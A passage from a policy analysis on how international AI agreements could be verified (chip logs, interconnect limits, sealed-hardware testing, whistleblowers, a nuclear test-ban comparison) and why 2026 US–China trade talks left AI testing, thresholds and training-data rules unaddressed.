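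Inspectors can compare the log with physical evidence. Network taps copy the data that passes between chips, and a computer that the inspectors trust repeats a random sample of the logged jobs to see whether the results match. Power meters help show whether the logged jobs account for all the work the chips did. The company must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone would reveal training that a state had deliberately disguised.

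They think a limit on connections between chips is more promising. When many chips train one model, they must keep exchanging large sets of corrections to it, whereas chips that answer questions mostly send out text. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. At 10 megabytes a second, a full set of corrections for a trillion-parameter model would take about 28 hours to leave a group, even at one byte per parameter. Someone could cheat by compressing the corrections or sending them less often, so the limit would need a wide margin. The limit is attractive because inspectors would not have to read any code or data.

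Engineers have started to build some of this equipment. Amodo is making a pilot system that combines network taps with repeated computation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing is testing its methods against a government-funded team of attackers, who publish the failures as well. Both companies have an interest in the field's success, so the published failures will be especially useful. A method that works on one rack would still have to work across a whole data centre whose owner was trying to defeat it.

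Negotiators would also have to choose what to verify. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes growing interest in proving that chips run only approved models. This is probably easier than checking that training follows the rules, but an agreement built on it would have to stop all training at the monitored sites. Lui warns against putting most of the field's effort into this approach.

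### Testing a model inside sealed hardware

Sealed hardware could let one government test another's model without seeing the weights or revealing its questions. It relies on a protected area of a chip, called a trusted execution environment, which even the chip's operator is not supposed to be able to look into. A test could work like this:

1. The developer gives the testers a hash of the model's weights.
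2. Both sides read and approve the testing program.
3. The chip produces cryptographic proof that it is running that program and nothing else.
4. The developer sends in the weights and the testers send in the questions, both encrypted so that only the sealed area can read them.
5. The program checks the weights against the hash, runs the test and releases only the agreed score.

Inspectors can later compare the hash of the submitted model with that of the model in use, to check that the developer did not submit a weaker one. Nvidia already offers a version of this technology, but Scher and Thiergart caution that existing chips may not be secure against a well-resourced state. Either China would also have to trust an American chip, or the United States would have to trust a Chinese one. Harack and colleagues suggest a data centre, possibly in a neutral location, whose hardware and code both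 governments have verified.

Secrecy makes the test worse, because anyone who sees only the score will miss technical faults that transcripts would reveal. Testers also learn most from a version of the model without safeguards, but if the developer then trains safeguards into the weights, the released version will have a different hash from the tested one. The developer would then have to prove that the released version came from the tested one, for instance by letting inspectors repeat the last stage of training.

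### Insiders and intelligence agencies

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews the closest to ready, because they need no new technology. Nobody knows how well they would work. If each person on a secret project had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 200 people would have an 87% chance of exposure within the year, but one with 20 people would have only an 18% chance. A government could reduce the risk of exposure by choosing loyal staff, and as models take over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people.

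Telling a rival power about a secret state project is normally a serious crime. An agreement would therefore have to require each government to protect people who report such projects to an agreed body, and citizens would have to trust their government to keep that promise.

Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the suspected country's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) uses the arms-control term "national technical means" for methods that need little or no access from that country. The agencies' findings can be hard to use, because a government that explains how it discovered a hidden data centre may lose the source. If it keeps the evidence secret, other countries have to trust its claim.

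### What remains hard to check

Large training runs are the easiest to verify because they need thousands of chips for months. Fine-tuning needs far less computation. Training a model of 70 billion parameters on another billion tokens takes about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which eight chips of the kind in the example could finish in a day and a half. Eight chips is below even the 16-chip limit in the draft superintelligence treaty, yet that much fine-tuning could be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

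Internal use of an unreleased model is also difficult to police. Power readings look much the same whether a model is helping its developer design a successor or serving customers. Inspectors could require the developer to register each model by its hash before any chip ran it. Amodo lists a similar claim among those that verification could support, namely that a company's internal research uses a particular model that has passed certain tests. Such checks would work only at sites the inspectors knew about.

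For open-weight models, there may be no such sites, so the last practical moment for a check is before publication.

Harack and colleagues expect that rules on AI-enabled weapons would be only partly verifiable even after five years of serious work, because the devices move around and governments will not let a rival inspect them.

### The nuclear test ban

Supporters of AI verification often cite nuclear arms control, but nuclear verification involves two different tasks. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, with James McKeon, 2026) separates the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks from checks between rival states. The agency looks for civilian nuclear material that a country has diverted to weapons, which is similar to looking for lawful chips being used for unlawful work. Rival states check whether each other's weapons and tests comply with an agreement.

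The 1963 test ban negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union show how hard the second job can be. The two countries were trying to ban all nuclear tests, including underground ones. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to investigate some tremors on site. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven.

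To illustrate the difference, suppose instruments picked up 70 unexplained tremors in a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors chose which to visit at random. Three visits would give them a 20% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would give them a 42% chance. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. But neither number of visits would guarantee finding a test, and no seismologist could have told the governments how much risk to accept. Each visit would also have given inspectors a chance to spy. The talks failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

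AI differs from nuclear testing in ways that mostly make inspection harder:

- Tremors cross borders, so foreign instruments can record them. A training run sends out no comparable signal, and inspectors depend much more on access.
- Under a full ban, any nuclear explosion is a violation. The same chips can do permitted work in the morning and forbidden work in the afternoon.
- An inspector at a test site might learn military secrets but could not walk away with a bomb. An inspector in a data centre might walk away with the model.

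A large AI training run usually takes weeks or months, so inspectors have more time to observe it than they would a nuclear explosion, which is over almost at once. But arms-control inspectors have had easier things to count. Under the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, they counted missiles and launchers, which had no civilian use.

### Optimists and sceptics

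Harack and colleagues make the best-supported optimistic case. They conclude that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, even assuming that training can be spread over many sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and spies use AI in ways a treaty might cover. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified. They propose six largely independent kinds of check, so that one could catch what another missed.

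Both reports date from July 2025, and serious work has barely begun. More than 100 researchers attended a workshop on such methods in May 2026, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). But two months later, the AI company employees who called for pacing said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do it, Fortune (2026) reported.

*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) is a December survey of the field by a non-expert. David thinks a pause on training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. An idle data centre is at least easy to recognise because it draws little power, but its chips would also be unavailable for all permitted uses.

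Daley objects that progress on one part of the problem can make another part worse. Better AI tools would help inspectors detect violations from a company's chip records, but also infer its secrets. The company's government would then want to hand over less information, and the remaining uncertainty would give opponents of the agreement a reason to demand more. He also points out that a country expecting a lasting advantage from its lead has little reason to accept any monitoring.

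Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* makes a similar criticism of a detailed plan for an international agreement. The plan itself estimates a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

Optimists can reply that better tools sometimes change what governments will sign. Harack and colleagues credit new ways of verifying missiles with helping to make the 1987 treaty possible. This doesn't answer Daley's point about a confident leader, but it is a good reason to build the tools before anyone needs them, because they take years to develop and a political opening might last only months.

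### Agreements that need little verification

Some agreements would need almost none of these verification measures. If governments exchanged testing methods, as the Carnegie Endowment suggests, each could try the methods it received on its own models. A government that receives an incident warning can likewise examine the systems named in it, but will not know how many warnings the other side has withheld.

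It is easy to check whether a developer has published safety results before each release, as promised. Other laboratories can also repeat the tests if the model is open-weight.

Research on verification is another candidate. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods in a way that both trust.

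Negotiators have a Cold War precedent to work from. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to try out their instruments. A similar experiment for AI could use a single rack of chips and an open-weight model. The two sides would take turns, one trying to cheat while the other watched.

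## Why trade talks put these questions off

The officials who lead the US–China talks on AI must also decide what happens to a tariff truce that expires on 10 January 2027. The trade promises they have made in 2026 specify tonnages and dollar amounts, but they have published nothing about how to test a model, what level of danger should trigger action, or what a developer should declare about its training data.

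### What the summits specified

The trade figures below come from the White House's May fact sheet and from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), which summarises the September fact sheet.

| Summit | Trade | AI | Testing, thresholds or training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | 200 Boeing aircraft; at least $17 billion of farm goods a year until 2028 | An agreement to talk, which only China announced at first | Nothing |
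| Washington, September | Lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction; at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in both 2027 and 2028 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Nothing |
| Shenzhen, November | No new figures | A pledge on military AI, in the American account only | Nothing |

In July, Asia Times expected frontier AI risks and intellectual property protection to top the September agenda. After the talks, CNA's *China, US agree to AI dialogue, tariff cuts on $30 billion* (2026) called the tariff cuts the clearest breakthrough.

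The trade results were less complete than they appear from the figures. Fortune (2026) reported that China promised tariff cuts in May without giving specifics, and that the American fact sheet left them out. In September the two sides agreed only on "recommendations" for the $30 billion. The new Board of Trade, which is supposed to carry them out, held its first meeting by video on 13 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

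Shenzhen was an exception to this pattern. American officials had warned beforehand that they would announce no Board of Trade agreements there. AsiaOne reported that Bessent came home describing a "robust discussion" of trade, without specifics, and a pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions. The leaders can apparently reach an understanding on AI even when no trade agreement is ready. But a rule on testing or data would cost companies money, which the pledge did not.

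### Agreements with allies

If trade talks always pushed these subjects aside, American deals with friendly governments should omit them too. Some do not.

In September 2025 the United States and Britain signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. They promised to strengthen the partnership between CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, work towards best practice in measuring AI models, improve their understanding of the most advanced models and exchange staff. A month later the United States signed memoranda containing similar passages with Japan and South Korea. None of the three memoranda is legally binding, and none sets a risk threshold or requires developers to disclose training data. Each still contains more about testing than all the US–China summit statements of 2026.

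The EU–US trade framework of August 2025 looks more like the US–China results. The United States capped its tariffs on most European goods at 15%, and the EU said it intended to buy $750 billion of American energy and at least $40 billion of American AI chips. The joint statement covers some digital trade barriers but does not mention AI testing or training data, although the EU's obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models had taken effect less than three weeks earlier.

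European officials had a good reason to leave those duties out. They had insisted that the EU's digital laws were not up for negotiation, and a paragraph on AI testing would have given the United States an opening to bargain over the AI Act. Leaving safety out of a trade deal can therefore protect an existing rule. The United States and China have no shared rule to protect, so leaving safety out of a deal between them means they still have none.

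### Amounts, deadlines and beneficiaries

Tariffs suit bargaining because negotiators can match one cut with another. If each government took ten percentage points off its duties on $30 billion of goods, importers in each country would save about $3 billion a year at unchanged volumes. Either government could restore the duties if the other broke the agreement. Negotiators cannot put a dollar value like that on a promise to test models for biological risks, and a government cannot take back a testing method once it has shared it.

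Trade promises also have obvious beneficiaries. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that a farm deal could help Trump in agricultural states after the Republicans' midterm losses. A safety test takes one company's time and money, while the benefits are spread across many people who may never know they were at risk.

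This explains the missing thresholds better than it explains the empty incident channel. Governments can attach numbers to a safety duty. The EU's Code, for example, gives developers two days to report the most serious incidents. American and Chinese negotiators could have set a similar deadline in September without putting a value on anything.

Negotiators had no pressing reason to settle these questions. When a tariff truce runs out, duties can rise and companies complain at once, but no penalty follows if an AI dialogue produces nothing. There was also little time for technical work. At the September summit, the governments promised another AI exchange by November, and the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen lasted an hour. The friendly governments in the International Network needed more than a year from their first meeting to publish even a preliminary consensus on testing.

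Deadlines have not guaranteed results on trade either. In September, the leaders extended the truce by two months but left its future and the final tariff cuts for their Miami meeting, which again leaves less time for AI.

### Chips, rare earths and avoided disputes

Trade negotiators have already bargained with security measures. China produces most of the world's rare earths, metals that carmakers and weapons manufacturers need for magnets and other parts. When it restricted exports in spring 2025, car production in the United States and Europe almost stopped, according to a speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) briefing. The speaker added that the United States had since used up many advanced weapons in the Middle East and would need rare earths to replace them.

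In the trade deal that autumn, according to the White House, China promised to effectively eliminate its controls on rare earths and end its retaliation against American chipmakers. In return, the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended its export blacklist to companies majority-owned by those already on it. Both governments thus showed they would trade away a restriction they had justified on security grounds.

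A month later the administration went further to protect the deal. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* reports that the administration paused plans to punish China for Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that may have exposed nearly every American's phone data. Officials feared that sanctions would damage the trade framework. This is the best-documented case of a technology dispute giving way to trade, but it concerned punishment for spying. An offer to exchange testing methods would be much less provocative.

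The administration has still taken up some disputes with China. It accused six Chinese companies of distillation about two weeks before Xi's visit in September, and it tightened chip controls on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the new rule requires foreign data centres serving Chinese companies to identify their end users.

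*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that suppliers need a licence for any data centre that serves companies based in China or certain other countries if its computing capacity exceeds 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports.

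The rule contains much of what the AI dialogue lacks, including a numerical threshold, a reporting schedule and a way to find out who is using the chips. Washington could write the rule quickly because it did not need China's agreement. At the efficiency assumed earlier for a secret training run, 760 chips would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, about a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. American officials are evidently willing to regulate fairly modest amounts of computing power when the purpose is to slow a rival.

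They may also be willing to bargain over the rule. Existing data centres have 90 days to obtain a licence, a period that ends after both the Miami meeting and the truce. Nothing published so far shows that either government plans to make the rule part of a deal.

The rule's authorship also complicates the AI talks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, although the bureau normally writes export controls. Bessent's department, which leads the AI dialogue, therefore helped write a rule aimed at Chinese developers. Chinese officials might reasonably wonder whether anything they told the Treasury about their models would shape the next restriction.

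Disputes over chips do not fully explain why safety talks are put off. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said after the May summit that the leaders had not discussed chip controls, and the November rule did not stop them from meeting three days later. The expected exchange of testing practices apparently did not happen in Shenzhen, but no available account attributes this to the rule. Officials readily air technology disputes in public, then leave them out of joint texts. The distillation accusations made headlines in September, yet neither government's summit statement mentioned training data.

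### Expertise without authority

Even a government that wanted to discuss model testing would need to send someone who understood it and could make commitments on behalf of other agencies. The Asia Society calls the shortage of such people the "expertise-authority gap". In July 2026 it argued that an effective institution would combine technical evaluation, security review, industrial policy, diplomacy and access to political leaders, which no agency in either country does.

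Bessent has Trump's confidence, but his small staff would have to coordinate many agencies that know more about AI than the Treasury does. His Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, also has a background in economic policy. The two countries' AI testers hardly know each other. The Asia Society notes that American officials, including those from CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even at international meetings both attended.

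When trade negotiators lack expertise in AI evaluation, a technical request can become a political dispute. Chinese researchers argue that they need access to a system to assess its safety, and people in Washington can easily interpret this as pressure to hand over American technology. An experienced evaluator could distinguish between kinds of access and explain that letting researchers question a model through its ordinary interface gives away far less than giving them a copy of its weights. A negotiator without this advice would probably refuse both.

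The 2024 Geneva meeting helps test whether trade officials are to blame, because they did not run it and it produced less than the trade-led talks of 2026. The Asia Society argues that the Geneva channel collapsed mainly because it relied on generalists who lacked technical capacity or authority over frontier models. MacCarthy and Schonander instead blame mismatched delegations. Both accounts suggest that keeping trade off the agenda achieves little if the wrong people attend, though one meeting is weak evidence.

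The agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea fit the Asia Society's explanation, because all three countries had government institutes that CAISI could work with. But the three countries were also American allies, so trust might explain the agreements just as well.

The lack of testing experts at the talks may also partly reflect limited interest in a testing agreement, since the White House could send CAISI's staff at short notice if it wanted one badly enough. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who thinks both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also "professed the value of AI for global competition". Governments that want to stay ahead in AI have less reason to send the experts.

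### What trade law already restricts

Some trade agreements affect AI rules even though their negotiators were not thinking about frontier models. Technology companies feared that foreign governments would demand their source code as a condition of entering their markets and pass it to local competitors. Negotiators responded with clauses that limit such demands.

The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), in force since 2020, has one of the broadest bans on forced disclosure of source code. No member may require "the transfer of, or access to, a source code of software" owned by another member's company as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using that software. The ban also covers "an algorithm expressed in that source code". A regulator or court can still demand the code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action,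 or judicial proceeding", subject to safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

The CPTPP, a trade pact whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and Britain, has a narrower ban than the USMCA. The ban covers only mass-market software, excludes software used for critical infrastructure and does not mention algorithms. The CPTPP lacks the USMCA's explicit exception for regulators' investigations, but its members can require changes to code so that it complies with their laws. Both agreements have general exceptions for security.

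Whether these clauses would obstruct a safety rule depends on what the rule asks for.

| Possible rule | Does it require source code? | Likely position under the USMCA |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a summary of training data | No | Outside the ban |
| Let a regulator question the model through its normal interface | No | Outside the ban |
| Hand over the model's weights | Unclear, because training produces weights and nobody writes them as code | Open to dispute |
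| Let inspectors repeat part of the training | Yes, they need the training program | Allowed in a specific inspection; doubtful as a routine condition of sale |

A government could therefore adopt most of the provenance and testing rules now in force without breaching the ban. It is less clear whether it could require every foreign developer to submit its training code before release. A company could argue that a blanket requirement is not a "specific" inspection, and the government would answer that it inspects each model individually. This issue arises in practice under the EU's AI Act, which allows the Commission to request source code when evaluating a general-purpose model. The EU is not a party to the USMCA, but an evaluation of one named model would probably fall within the same kind of exception.

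Governments have taken the possible conflict seriously. In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for a source code clause in World Trade Organization (WTO) talks, saying it wanted room for debate about regulating technology.

None of this explains the delay between the United States and China. China does not belong to the USMCA, the United States does not belong to the CPTPP, and China's 2021 application to join the CPTPP, even if accepted, would not create obligations between the two. The closest rule they share is in the "Phase One" trade deal of January 2020, in which China agreed that its regulators would request no more confidential business information than they needed and would not show it to outside experts who competed with the company that supplied it. A testing agreement could borrow those limits, which address one of developers' main fears.

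### The case for the trade channel

Trade officials may postpone questions about AI safety, but without them there might be no AI dialogue at all. The current talks grew out of Bessent's trade negotiations, according to the Asia Society. Bessent and He Lifeng meet regularly and can take a proposal to their leaders within days, which technical experts cannot do. Trade has also given Trump and Xi a reason to plan four meetings in 2026, and each is an opportunity to add something on AI.

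Trade bodies also have long experience with product testing. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which binds both the United States and China, requires members to accept foreign test results whenever possible, provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedures are as reliable as their own. The agreement covers goods, so it would probably not apply to a model that people use over the internet. But its principle is close to what mutual recognition of AI tests would need, as is that of the OECD's system for chemical data.

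A trade agreement can give regulators a mandate to recognise each other's tests and inspections, but the regulators still have to assess each other's work before they will rely on it. This happened with medicines. In 1998 the United States and the EU signed a deal to recognise several kinds of each other's tests and inspections, including inspections of medicine factories. The medicines part remained largely unused because the regulators were not ready to rely on each other. They assessed each other's work in detail before a revised version took effect in 2017, and the American regulator did not recognise the inspectorates of every EU member state until 2019.

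### Linking or separating the tracks

The best argument for keeping AI inside a wider negotiation is that each side wants something different. The United States wants Chinese developers to test their open-weight models before publishing them, while China wants fewer restrictions on chips. Negotiators who can discuss only safety cannot trade one for the other. If a threshold or a data declaration burdens one country more than the other, a concession elsewhere may be the only way to get its agreement.

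That bargain could defeat its own purpose. Better chips would help Chinese companies train more capable models, which would make testing more urgent. Each side would also have an incentive to withhold easy safety measures until it got something in return, even measures it wanted for its own protection.

The British case shows another danger, which is that unrelated trade disputes can stall cooperation on AI. The Technology Prosperity Deal, which included a promise to cooperate on testing AI models, was to take effect alongside progress on a broader trade agreement. In December 2025 Washington suspended it, reportedly because of frustration over subjects such as food standards and Britain's tax on digital services. Technical work continued through the International Network, which was separate from the trade talks. CAISI and the British institute both belonged to the network, and its members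 published their consensus on evaluation two months after the suspension.

The same thing could happen on a larger scale if the US–China truce collapses. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington as tests of the improved relationship. An AI dialogue run by the same officials would be easy to cancel.

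Separating AI safety talks from trade talks would not protect them from other disputes. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks, which had nothing to do with trade, because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. A purely technical group can also meet for years without influencing anyone who decides whether to release a model.

Which officials should handle a measure probably depends on how much each side must give up. Exchanging basic testing methods and naming contacts for incident warnings require little, so technical agencies could handle them on their own schedule. Common thresholds and honest declarations about distillation would impose real losses on companies, and only officials with the leaders' backing could offer anything in return. In Miami, trade negotiators could name the agencies for a technical group and schedule its first meeting before 10 January, since they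 will have little time to arrange one if the truce lapses.
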